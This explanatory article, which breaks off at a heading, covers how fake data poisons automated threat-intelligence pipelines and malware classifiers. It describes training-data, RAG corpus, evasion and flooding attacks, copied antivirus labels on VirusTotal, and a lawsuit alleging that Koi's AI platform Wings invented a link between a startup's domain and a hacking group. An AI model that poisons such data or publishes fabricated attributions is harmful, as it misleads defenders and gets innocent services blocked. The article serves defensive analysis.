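# Poisoning of automated cyber-threat intelligence by fake data

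## How threat reports become attack detection, and where false ones enter

Cyber-threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their methods and their traces that defenders gather to recognise and stop attacks. Much of it comes as ordinary prose in vendors' reports, security blogs, news articles and posts on social media or hacker forums. There is far more of this than analysts can read, so security teams run a CTI pipeline, which is software that collects the texts, selects the relevant ones, extracts what matters and passes the results to analysts or directly to the systems that monitor a network. Anyone who can publish in the sources it collects from can put material into the pipeline. Poisoning threat intelligence, in the broad sense, means putting in fabricated or misleading material this way.

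Teams accept that exposure because open sources are fast. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites earlier work that found security-relevant tweets up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed the corresponding flaw. A team can limit itself to a list of trusted sources, but it loses some of that lead time, and the list becomes less reliable as sources go out of date or attackers compromise them. The paper merges the designs of many earlier systems into one reference pipeline with five stages: collection, machine analysis, monitoring and validation, threat scoring, and action.

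### One report, five stages

In an invented example, a researcher writes on her blog that malware she names GreyHeron arrives in fake invoices, sets itself to start whenever the user logs in, and receives commands from a server at the domain billing-update.example.

At the collection stage, the pipeline only gathers text. It downloads her post along with thousands of other texts from social media, blogs, vendors and CVE, the public list that gives each known software flaw an identifier.

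Machine analysis then extracts facts from the post. A classifier typically decides whether the post is about security, and the pipeline discards it if it isn't. Other models then label "GreyHeron" as a malware name and "billing-update.example" as a domain, and identify how the two are related. Systems differ in which of these techniques they use and in what order.

An alert now appears on a dashboard in the security operations centre, the room or team that watches an organisation's systems. In this monitoring and validation stage, a human analyst checks the alert and confirms or rejects it. Confirmed alerts go into a structured format that other organisations can use.

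Threat scoring rates a threat's severity, from low to critical, by how much damage it could do, and sets a priority, which determines how soon someone must respond. GreyHeron might receive a severity of "high" and a priority of "within 24 hours". In the action stage, the team blocks the domain, searches old network logs for computers that have already contacted it, and compares the campaign with those of known groups.

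Some systems feed alerts that analysts have confirmed back into the training data, and the classifier learns from them at its next retraining. This keeps the classifier up to date as attackers' vocabulary changes. But if the GreyHeron post was fabricated and the analyst missed it, the training data now includes a false example that an analyst has confirmed. Detectors that don't use text can have the same weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain as the machinery's behaviour changes. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor signals during retraining can teach such a detector to ignore a later attack.

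The five stages are one way to divide the process. In *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues (2023) group the phases of the older "intelligence life cycle" into six, beginning with planning, in which an organisation decides what it needs to know, and ending with feedback. For studying poisoning, the five-stage Lisbon scheme is more useful because it shows which component handles a false text next.

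### What the extracted facts look like

The domain in the GreyHeron post is an indicator of compromise, a concrete trace of an attack. Other indicators include file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and network addresses. Indicators are popular because a machine can match them against traffic automatically, but Cheng, Bajaber and colleagues (2024) point out in *CTINEXUS* that they carry limited knowledge and soon go out of date. The GreyHeron domain, for example, stops being useful for detecting new attacks once the criminals switch to another one.

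Attackers change their habits more slowly than their domains. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue that gives standard names and identifiers to attackers' tactics (what they want to achieve at each step) and techniques (how they do it). GreyHeron's method of starting at login, for example, has the identifier T1547.001. A defender who knows this technique can watch for it whatever domain the malware uses. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks in the October 2026 release.

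Organisations need a common format to pass such facts on. STIX is a standard language for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol designed to carry it between systems. OASIS maintains both standards, and its *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* illustrates the language with a small graph. A campaign against a bank links to the group behind it, the group to its malware, and the malware to a malicious domain, a technique and an indicator. Because machines can read the format, automated defences can deploy in seconds rather than hours or days. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* covers products that detect and mitigate threats as well as those that store intelligence, and its use cases include sharing confidence values alongside indicators. The format does not check whether a claim is true, so a false domain written in valid STIX spreads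 as quickly as a real one.

A knowledge graph stores the same kind of material permanently, as entities and the relations between them. Cheng and colleagues' system builds one from triplets (head entity, relation, tail entity), so the blog post would yield (GreyHeron, communicates with, billing-update.example). Earlier systems did this with grammatical rules or specially trained models. *CTIFoundry* (2026) says the move to language models largely solved the problem of extraction quality. The older tools made mistakes even without an attacker. When Cheng and colleagues ran three of them on a 2023 report about the Akira ransomware, one treated the ransom note as the subject of the verb "leave" instead of its object, and all three missed the link between the gang and its malware. A wrong relation in a graph is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

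In the last form, the report stays as text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model fetches relevant texts from a collection and then uses them to answer a question. *OntoLogX* (2025) argues that this suits threat intelligence because the entries are often incomplete or ambiguous, and a model needs background to interpret them. An analyst can ask such a system what is known about GreyHeron and receive an answer drawn from the blog post, without anyone having to turn the post into a graph or a rule.

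### Four attacks

Training-data poisoning puts false or mislabelled examples in the data a model learns from. The attacker changes the model indirectly, and deleting the false post does not undo the change, which lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability poisoning, which makes a model worse overall, from targeted poisoning, which alters its answers on a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the model errs only on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose.

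Corpus poisoning places false documents in the collection that a model searches, without changing the model itself. One document may be enough. The same taxonomy cites Phantom, a method that steers a RAG system's output with a single planted text. The effect lasts as long as the document stays in the collection and comes up in searches. Removing the document ends the effect immediately, but does not undo decisions that people made based on the system's answers. A false entry in a knowledge graph behaves in much the same way.

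In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the trained model misclassifies, leaving the model and its collection intact. The error affects only that input, but its consequences can last longer, because a domain added to a block list after one misclassified post stays there until someone removes it.

In a flooding attack, the attacker sends so many deceptive items that real ones become hard to find. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* defines the aim as making analysts waste time on incorrect detections. It also covers AI agents, which an attacker can cause to take many trivial actions that each require human review. The flood ends when the attacker stops sending items and the team clears the backlog. Shafee and colleagues add that analysts who keep seeing false alerts gradually lose trust in the classifier.

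They also rank the attacks by the effort each requires. Evasion needs only public tools and no access to the model. Flooding needs sustained activity and moderate computing resources. Poisoning through the feedback loop needs patience and varied texts convincing enough to get past human analysts. It also depends on evasion, because a text that the classifier rejects never reaches the dashboard or the training set. This dependence is specific to this design. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware classifiers whose training files come from threat-intelligence platforms to which anyone, including attackers, can submit, and whose labels come from antivirus signatures or other external methods, with no analyst screening the data before training.

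### Hiding a threat and inventing one

An attacker can use any of the four either to keep a real threat from being noticed or to make defenders believe in a threat that does not exist.

An attacker's classic aim is to avoid detection. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* describes data crafted to stop a model from identifying content correctly, for instance to evade a virus detector. A poisoner with the same aim would try to get malware into the training data labeled "clean".

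Invention is the easier of the two to attempt with text, because the attacker needs only somewhere to post, not malware or access to the victim. The invented text can be a false report, such as a post that announces a working exploit for a real flaw and wrongly adds that no patch exists. It can also be an imitation text, which copies the style of an alert but has no security content. One example in *False Alarms, Real Damage* describes a software upgrade in the layout of a vulnerability notice, with an official-looking identifier and a score of ten out of ten. An imitation text exploits a classifier's reliance on vocabulary and layout, but a careful reader can see through it. A false report is about security, so the classifier correctly accepts it, and only someone who checks the facts will find the error.

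The harm also differs. A hidden threat may lead to an undetected intrusion, while an invented one wastes time and may cause an automated defence to block a legitimate service if the false indicator is a domain the organisation needs. Invented threats can also help hide real ones. Flooding can give cover to a real threat, and if enough invented threats are accepted, the feedback loop can make a classifier worse at recognising real alerts.

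### Counting the errors

Most experiments in this field report their results as four numbers, all calculated from one table. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 posts, 100 of which are actually about security.

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related (100) | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Unrelated (900) | 40 false positives (FP) | 860 true negatives (TN) |

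Precision is the share of accepted posts that are right:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 120 = 67%

Recall is the share of security-related posts that the classifier accepts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%

F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 73%

The false positive rate is the share of unrelated posts that get in:

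false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 40 / 900 = 4.4%

If an attacker adds 100 imitation texts and the classifier accepts 97 of them, the rate Shafee and colleagues measured for one specialised model, false positives rise from 40 to 137. Precision falls to 37% and F1 to 50%. Recall stays at 80%, because the classifier still accepts the same 80 genuine posts. The false positive rate is 97% among the attacker's texts but 13.7% among all unrelated posts, including the attacker's. A figure like 97% measures how well the attack works on texts written for it, so it does not mean that the classifier now accepts nearly everything.

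The label in this table records whether a post is about security, not whether its claims are true, so a wholly fabricated GreyHeron report counts as a true positive when the classifier accepts it. A pipeline's precision and recall could improve even as it filled up with false reports.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning usually lowers precision, recall and F1 enough to be detected. A team can rely on this only if it measures them on examples the attacker has not touched. These metrics offer little help against targeted poisoning, because a handful of changed answers hardly affects an average.

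### Four meanings of "detection effectiveness"

Claims that poisoned intelligence weakens attack detection can refer to at least four abilities. The first is recognising a relevant report, which is the classifier's task in the table above. The second is extracting the right facts from that report. The third is judging an alert, where an analyst or a model decides whether an event on the network deserves a response. The fourth is stopping an intrusion, which is what the organisation pays for.

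Researchers have measured how well software extracts information and writes detection rules far more often than whether it can tell if a report is true. Cheng and colleagues report an F1 of 87.65% for extracting triplets from 150 real reports. This score compares the output with what each report contains, so an extractor that accurately copies a false domain gets full marks. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) evaluates generated rules in Sigma, a common format for detection rules, separately for valid form, match with the source report and coverage of its attack techniques. None of these measures shows whether the report is true. Every model tested wrote the rules' logical conditions with 100% correctness, but correct form does not ensure good coverage. One system in the comparison produced comparatively few rules, partly because it concentrated on indicators.

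*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to actual detection. The benchmark gives AI agents threat reports and a working environment, has them write detection rules, and scores the results against emulated attacks on Linux machines, cloud platforms and a container service. The best of 16 models reached a reward of 0.637. The reward counts good intermediate steps as well as final detections, so it is not the share of attacks caught. Because the attacks are emulated, there is also no victim who must react in time.

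Worse performance at one stage does not prove worse performance at the next. If the classifier misses the GreyHeron post, the same domain may arrive the next day from a commercial feed. If the extractor accepts a false domain that no employee ever visits, the resulting rule never fires. An analyst may catch the error, or a control that uses no threat intelligence may stop the malware. But a one-point drop in the classifier's recall does serious damage if the missed post describes an attack under way. An experiment that measures only F1 therefore cannot show whether later stages suffer, or by how much.

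### Where the worry began

Poisoning attacks feed false data to a system that learns from it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that derived signatures for computer worms from suspicious network traffic. Researchers generated fake suspicious traffic with misleading patterns, and the software built its signatures on those patterns. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

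In 2019, Mahlangu, January and colleagues at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research gave an early warning in *‘Data Poisoning’*, which called poisoning the Achilles heel of threat-intelligence systems. They argued that new malware now faces machine-learning detectors as soon as it appears, so attackers have turned from writing better malware to corrupting what the detectors learn. The paper supports this with a literature review but no documented case. Shafee and colleagues observe that confirmed poisoning of a threat-intelligence platform by an adversary still rarely becomes public.

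The South African team also built a pipeline. It gathered 2,562,011 records from public lists of phishing sites and malicious domains, and cleansing cut them to 1,175,552. The team reasonably calls the missing 54% noise and a cause for concern, but the cleansing it describes removes duplicates and empty values, so the figure doesn't show how much of the data was poisoned. The team then rated sources, partly by how many other systems use them, a method similar to but rougher than the credibility scoring others had proposed in 2018. It also protected each stored object with encryption and a hash, so that altering a record would change its hash and set off an alarm.

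That protects against tampering inside the database. The protection may be weaker than Mahlangu and colleagues suppose, because the "hash values" they display have 24 characters, while SHA-1, the method they name, produces 40 in the same notation. The strings look like the serial identifiers that a database assigns to a record whatever it contains. Even a sound hash would preserve a false report exactly as it arrived. Mahlangu and colleagues concede that their solution assumes trusted sources, and they write that the picture changes completely if the incoming data already contains poison that mimics trusted data.

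## Harmless and altered files uploaded to a shared malware-scanning service

Antivirus companies encountered false data from trusted sources about ten years before Mahlangu and colleagues wrote about the problem. The companies trusted data from one another, and they exchanged much of it through VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service checks items with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists and shows each product's verdict separately. It shares the results with the uploader and with the companies behind the scanners, which use them to improve their own products, so each upload adds to the data that many vendors use. Paying customers may also obtain the file itself.

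VirusTotal only gathers scanners' verdicts. In *Contributors*, it disclaims responsibility for false positives (harmless files that a scanner flags as malicious) and refers complaints to the company whose product made the mistake.

### From verdict to label

A verdict on a file becomes a label when someone else treats it as true. An analyst may do this when looking up a file hash from a threat report, and a vendor does it when it adds a detection because its rivals already have one. The practice is still spreading. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, now displays VirusTotal's results beside model files and datasets.

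Researchers reuse scanners' verdicts in bulk. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 115 conference papers from 2008 to 2018 that had used VirusTotal, mostly to label data. Of the 93 papers that explained their method, 82 called a file malicious if the number of scanners flagging it reached a threshold. In 50 papers that threshold was one, so a single scanner's mistake could cause a harmless file to be labeled as malware in a training set.

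A file's verdict can also depend on the date of the lookup. Zhu and colleagues had 65 scanners recheck 14,423 files every day for more than a year, and over half of the changes in verdict were reversed the next day. Yet 104 of the 115 papers had taken only one snapshot of the verdicts.

### Kaspersky's ten false labels

A German computer magazine was the first to test whether antivirus vendors copy each other's verdicts. It made a harmless file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

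Kaspersky repeated the test for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. According to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*, the company created 20 clean files, added a fake detection for 10 of them, and uploaded all 20 again over the next few days. After 10 days, other companies' products flagged all 10 falsely labelled files, with up to 14 companies making the mistake.

Fourteen is a maximum, and the copying was less uniform than that number suggests. ESET, a rival whose own product had not flagged the files, pointed out in *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors detected only one or two of them. At least one vendor called the files "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky gave no result for the ten files without a fake detection. These could have served as a control, because any detections by other products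 would have been false alarms that Kaspersky's label had not caused. Kaspersky conceded that overcautious detection rules probably explained some of the verdicts, so the test shows that labels spread but not how many of the detections were copies.

The false labels may also have affected files outside the test. ESET cited a press report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. It asked whether vendors had derived a general rule from Kaspersky's fakes. If they had, withdrawing the ten labels would not have fully undone the damage.

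Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Cheap tests used hundreds of thousands of files, far more than a tester could examine, so testers relied partly on other scanners' results. A product that correctly passed a harmless file lost points if rivals had flagged the file, which gave vendors a reason to copy rivals' detections. Kaspersky admitted that other scanners' verdicts had also influenced some of its own detections. ESET replied that the problem was the failure to check samples, whatever the type of test. The two companies soon settled most of their differences in a joint statement, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, which added that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed using the service to validate samples.

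Such a cascade can begin without anyone planting a false label. Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files, which it openly described as harmless. He said seven products flagged them anyway, and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never marked the files as bad. Sharov blamed copying, but his account doesn't rule out that some products made the same mistake on their own.

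### The allegations of 2015

Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees later accused the company of secretly tricking products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into flagging harmless files, Menn (2015) reported for Reuters in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*. They said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals he thought were copying his software. According to the sources in iTnews' fuller version of the report, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the campaign ran on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013.

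In the method they described, which differs from the 2010 test, engineers would take a common, legitimate program, insert bad code so that it looked infected, and send it anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival would be justified in flagging the altered file. But if its detection was loose enough to match the original too, its antivirus product would disable a working program on customers' computers. This attack can succeed even if every vendor does its own analysis.

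Kaspersky denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors, and called such conduct unethical and legally questionable. It said it had also been a victim in November 2012, when someone manipulated it into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

There is good evidence that somebody carried out such attacks. Dennis Batchelder, who directed anti-malware research at Microsoft, recalled that many customers complained in March 2013 because Microsoft's product had quarantined printer code. He traced the error to a legitimate file into which someone had inserted bad code. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files altered the same way. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, the last in early 2013.

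The evidence about who did it is much weaker. The accusation against Kaspersky rests on the word of two anonymous former employees. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer case, and Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit. Sharov, a competitor with no obvious reason to protect Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity that he was not convinced by the accusation. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who were playing tricks on the industry.

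### Mutated ransomware

The security company McAfee reported the best-known case in which someone may have poisoned a machine-learning detector through VirusTotal. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as an incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning".

McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples of it to the platform within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar, and all had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that someone had made "mutants" of one original with a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Most of the mutants would not run, but several vendors began to classify them as part of the ransomware family.

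Those statements are observations, or close to it, but the entry also claims that the mutants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify the family. It names no model or vendor and gives no error rate from before or after the uploads. The labels may have been correct, since a broken copy of ransomware still derives from ransomware. Such copies could teach a model to look for the wrong features, but someone would have to measure whether they did. The clearest distortion was in the intelligence itself, because a single file and its mutants made a ransomware family look more active than it was.

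McAfee's evidence doesn't establish intent either. ATLAS gives the actor as "Unknown" and lists no references. A saboteur could have uploaded the mutants, but so could a criminal checking which versions escaped detection or a student trying out the tool. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the ATLAS description almost word for word, so it isn't an independent source.

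The McAfee case lacks a before-and-after comparison, but an experiment in *MalFusion* provides one. Shaila G and Faloutsos altered the text messages inside malware for small internet-connected devices and uploaded the results to VirusTotal. The average number of scanners that flagged the malware fell from about 25 to between two and three. Two weeks later, the average for the same files was back above 20, so the vendors had evidently updated their detection after the upload.

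The researchers then put the altered messages into a harmless number-sorting program that no scanner had flagged. On average, about seven scanners flagged the altered files, and between 22 and 23 did when the researchers resubmitted them a year later, in October 2022. Since the researchers had invented the altered wording, their own malware uploads most likely caused the scanners to treat it as a sign of malware. The experiment used only one harmless program, and its results can't distinguish vendors that learned from the uploads from those that copied other vendors. But they do show that an outsider can create a lasting false alarm in commercial products just by uploading files.

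### A classifier trained on altered files

Commercial vendors don't publish their training data, so researchers study the effect of poisoning on their own classifiers. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) compared two kinds of altered Windows programs: adversarial malware files, which are malicious but altered so that a classifier accepts them as harmless, and adversarial benign files, which are harmless but altered to look malicious. To make the benign files, they took existing tools for generating adversarial malware and reversed the goal, so that the tools stopped when the classifier flagged the file as malicious.

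Depending on the tool, 16% to 98% of the altered harmless files evaded the classifier they were built to fool, compared with 36% to 93% of the altered malware.

For the poisoning tests, the researchers mixed these files into the training data of a new classifier. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and represented each program as 2,381 numbers. They tested it on 200,000 other files, half of them malicious. To make the results comparable, they set the alarm threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and measured how much malware it caught.

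| Training data | Malware caught | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 files, none altered | 62.44% | 37.56% |
| 2,000 files, 10% altered, lowest of 16 results | 59.58% | 40.42% |
| 2,000 files, 10% altered, highest of 16 results | 63.84% | 36.16% |
| 30,000 files, 10% altered harmless files | 83.88% | 16.12% |
| 30,000 files, 10% altered malware | 86.07% | 13.93% |
| 30,000 files, 10% a mixture of both | 86.43% | 13.57% |

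Only the small training set allows a direct comparison with an unpoisoned classifier. In the worst case, poisoning lowered the detection rate by 2.86 percentage points, so the classifier missed 2,860 more of the 100,000 malicious files. Four of the 16 poisoned classifiers did slightly better than the clean one. With so few training files, differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

In the larger test, each kind of altered file came from several tools at once. Altered harmless files did more damage than altered malware, by 2.19 points at this threshold and by about one point or slightly more at looser ones. Kozák and Jureček therefore call harmless files the more effective poison. They give no figure for a clean classifier trained on 30,000 files, so readers can't tell from the table how much harm either kind did in total.

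Two details of the design make the results harder to interpret. The paper describes 10% of the training set as poisoned, but it counts replacing one whole class, which is half of the set, as 100%. The true share may therefore be 5%. The altered files also seem to have kept their correct labels. If so, the test left out the false labelling that did the damage in Kaspersky's demonstration. It would also closely resemble adversarial training, a defence the paper describes, in which developers add correctly labelled altered files so that a classifier learns to recognise them.

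Attacks with a narrower aim can do much more damage. Kozák and Jureček cite a 2019 experiment by Sasaki and colleagues in which poisoning 15% of the training data made a detector miss over 80% of selected malware, with little effect on its detection of the rest.

Even Kozák and Jureček relied on shared verdicts, looking up their programs on VirusTotal to confirm which were harmless and which were malicious.

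### What five matching verdicts are worth

Looking up a file is reassuring because many products rarely make the same mistake by chance, but this holds only if they classify the file independently.

Suppose users upload 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Each of five scanners catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless files. If the scanners err independently, the chance that all five flag a given harmless file is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 0.05, or one in twenty. In the middle row below, the four copy the fifth scanner half the time and otherwise work independently.

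| How the other four decide | Malicious files flagged by all five | Harmless files flagged by all five | Share of these files that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33 of 100 | 0.0003 of 900 | over 99.99% |
| Copy half the time | 52 of 100 | 3.4 of 900 | 94% |
| Always copy | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |

A single scanner's alarm would also be right 64% of the time, so four perfect copies add no information. With partial copying, agreement still has some value, but the number of unanimous mistakes rises from almost none to three or four.

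These figures assume that errors are accidental. An attacker can choose the file and make sure that the leader gets it wrong, as Kaspersky did with its own product. The other four products will then all agree with the leader once in 160,000 attempts if they are independent, about once in 13 if they copy half the time, and every time if they always copy.

Real scanners are somewhere in between. Zhu and colleagues found groups of scanners whose verdicts were strongly correlated or identical, and found that some scanners very probably influenced the verdicts of others. Copying may be the reason, but some companies also license another company's detection software. Scanners can also share a flawed shortcut, such as treating disguised code as a sign of malware. When Zhu and colleagues disguised the code of harmless programs, as legitimate developers sometimes do to protect their software, several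 scanners raised false alarms, including some with a high reputation.

Vendors also have a practical reason to copy one another. ESET noted in 2010 that a laboratory could receive tens of thousands of samples a day, too many for people to examine. A vendor that ignored its rivals' findings would take longer to protect its customers. A rival's verdict is a good reason to examine a file sooner, but a verdict adopted without examining the file shouldn't count as a second opinion.

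### How vendors and services check labels

Files are easier to check than false written reports because a vendor can run them and see what they do. Most checks rely on this or on a collection of programs already known to be safe. Sharov said Dr.Web has an internal system that tests incoming samples against known clean files. This method is limited because no company can collect every legitimate program. AVG's former technology chief said the waves of bad samples stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection. Kaspersky also said it had strengthened its defences against false samples. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that vendors had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without question.

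The following year, VirusTotal (2016) announced that a scanning company must put its own scanner on the public site before it can receive other companies' antivirus results through the paid service. New scanners also need a certification or independent reviews that follow the practices of AMTSO, an industry body for testing standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, the antivirus company Trend Micro claimed that some smaller firms had been using VirusTotal's data instead of their own detection patterns. The new rules make it harder to rely entirely on others' work, but a company that has a scanner can still copy a label.

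VirusTotal's Monitor service deals more directly with false labels. Software developers upload their own programs to a private store, and VirusTotal rescans them periodically with the latest detection rules. If a scanner flags a program, VirusTotal shares the file only with that scanner's vendor, which can correct the mistake. This replaces a vote among scanners with the developer's knowledge of the program. But it protects only programs that developers enrol, and it depends on those developers uploading clean files.

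Researchers who need labels can choose a better threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that requiring several scanners to agree makes labels more stable over time, and they advise against giving correlated scanners equal weight. A higher threshold does not help once a mistake has spread to enough scanners. Shaila G and Faloutsos counted a file as malware if eight scanners flagged it. In 2021, more than eight scanners flagged six of their 70 harmless programs with altered messages. A year later, the programs averaged far more than eight flags each.

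## A disputed vendor report and other false claims that reached defenders

Vendors can't test a claim in a threat report by running it, as they can with a file. On 30 December 2025, Koi Security, a company that analyses browser extensions and other software, published a report on a Chinese hacking operation. The report listed a domain belonging to MeetingTV, a US videoconferencing startup, as part of the operation's infrastructure. Six weeks later, Koi withdrew that claim for lack of evidence. MeetingTV has sued, alleging that an AI system made up the connection and that security products then blocked its services.

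### What Koi reported

Koi attributed three campaigns of malicious browser extensions to one group, which it named DarkSpectre. According to The Hacker News' *DarkSpectre Browser Extension* (2025), the campaigns had affected more than 8.8 million users over seven years. In the most recently discovered campaign, Zoom Stealer, 18 extensions with 2.2 million users collected the links, passwords and participant lists of online meetings. Koi placed the group in China based on evidence that included servers on Alibaba Cloud, Chinese text in the code and fraud schemes aimed at Chinese online shops.

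CyberInsider's *DarkSpectre extensions harvest meeting data from 2.2 million browsers* retells the chain of inferences that ended at MeetingTV's domain. While mapping the infrastructure of an older campaign, Koi found a Chrome extension called Twitter X Video Downloader that gathered meeting data. This led it to 17 more extensions that did the same. The operation supposedly hid its databases behind respectable-looking domains, including zoomcorder.com, the address of a real recording service owned by MeetingTV. The fraud against Chinese shops was part of the older campaign, so the case for Chinese involvement in Zoom Stealer depended heavily on that first extension.

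### The lawsuit and the defence

On 12 February 2026, 44 days after publication, Koi removed one MeetingTV domain from the report and added a note. In the note, which Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) quotes, Koi explained that the domain had appeared in code it analysed, but that it had found no evidence linking the domain to the hackers or their infrastructure. This is the firmest evidence of an error, since it comes from the company that made the claim.

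MeetingTV filed its complaint on 18 March in the federal court for Southern California. Law360's *Michael Burshteyn (San Francisco, CA)*, a list of one lawyer's cases, classifies it as libel and slander. On 14 April, Palo Alto Networks (2026), a much larger security company, announced that it had completed its purchase of Koi. MeetingTV added Palo Alto Networks as a defendant in an amended complaint, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) dates to 13 May.

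MeetingTV alleges that Koi's AI platform, Wings, produced the false link and that Koi published it without adequate human checks. MeetingTV also says Koi never contacted it before publication, according to TechRadar's *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance*. SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations* describes an allegation that Koi was negotiating its sale at the time and wanted a striking report to show off Wings and raise the price.

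These are allegations, and Axios points out that the court filings contain no direct evidence that AI produced the disputed claim. MeetingTV infers this largely from Twitter X Video Downloader, an extension that it says does not exist and that it cannot find among the extension identifiers in Koi's report. The list that The Hacker News published weakens this inference. It includes a Chrome extension called "X (Twitter) Video Downloader" and a Firefox one called "Twiter X Video Downloader", each with an identifier, and a careless human could have garbled either name. The list also includes a "Zoomcoder Extension", one letter short of the name of MeetingTV's service, but does not name its publisher.

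If the domain did appear in the code, as Koi wrote in its note, then nobody hallucinated it. Instead, either a person or Wings wrongly assumed that a domain found in suspect code belonged to the attacker's infrastructure.

In April, Koi asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that cybersecurity research is protected speech and that the report never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker. Koi also said vendors may have had other reasons to block the domains, such as online complaints and a separate report by the security firm Proofpoint. Michael Robertson, MeetingTV's chief executive, told Axios that he had resolved the Proofpoint dispute quickly.

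Robertson also heads WebinarTV (Hoodline, 2026), which has drawn its own complaints. 404 Media's *WebinarTV Secretly Scraped Zoom Meetings of Anonymous Recovery Programs* quotes Zoom as saying that WebinarTV enters meetings through publicly shared links and records them with browser extensions or other tools. A comment under Robertson's name on Schneier on Security's *Company that Secretly Records and Publishes Zoom Meetings* (2026) says the site records only free, public webinars. This controversy might explain why some vendors kept a block in place, but it explains less well why the blocking started, because the coverage dates from March 2026 onward and MeetingTV says the blocking began at the end of December.

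In the latest reported step, Palo Alto Networks moved to dismiss the lawsuit. In the motion, quoted in CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*, the company calls the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging" and argues that researchers need protection when they make good-faith errors on matters of public interest. There is no reported ruling on whether the report defamed MeetingTV, whether AI was involved or whether the report caused the blocks.

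### From a published claim to a blocklist

Koi's argument that it never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker may persuade a judge, but it doesn't affect whether a firewall blocks MeetingTV's domain. Reports like Koi's usually include a list of indicators of compromise, and Koi's list included that domain. Other companies' software copies the entries without the surrounding explanation and gives each a label such as "malicious". Vendors then send the labelled entries to products that filter web traffic. These products block any connection that matches an entry, whether it belongs to the attacker, a hijacked service or an innocent bystander.

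Governments pass such lists on as well. On 2 January 2026, three days after Koi published its report, the UAE Cyber Security Council repeated Koi's findings in *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026), attached a file of indicators, and advised readers to block malicious domains and pass the warning to subsidiaries and partners. The Council wrote that it "has observed" the campaign, but its only reference is Koi's report. The text of the advisory does not mention MeetingTV, so it is not evidence for how this domain came to be blocked. It does show how an official advisory that repeats one company's blog post can look like a second source. Malpedia, a public catalogue that covers hacking groups, also gives Koi's report as the only reference in its *DarkSpectre* entry.

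Some recipients check the indicators they receive. In CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre*, the data provider WhoisXML API describes checking Koi's 20 indicators, which included 12 domains and three subdomains. It added the subdomains' parent domains, making 15 domains, and used an AI tool to identify the legitimate ones. The tool identified eight, so at least five of Koi's own 12 domains looked legitimate, even if all three parents were among the eight. The company does not name the eight, and the tool may have misjudged some. A legitimate service can also belong on such a list if attackers used it, but blocking it cuts off its other users too.

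WhoisXML API then looked for domains registered with email addresses connected to the remaining indicators. It found 8,579, three of which were malicious. A false indicator left in at the start of such a search could cast suspicion on its owner's other domains.

### How a correction travels

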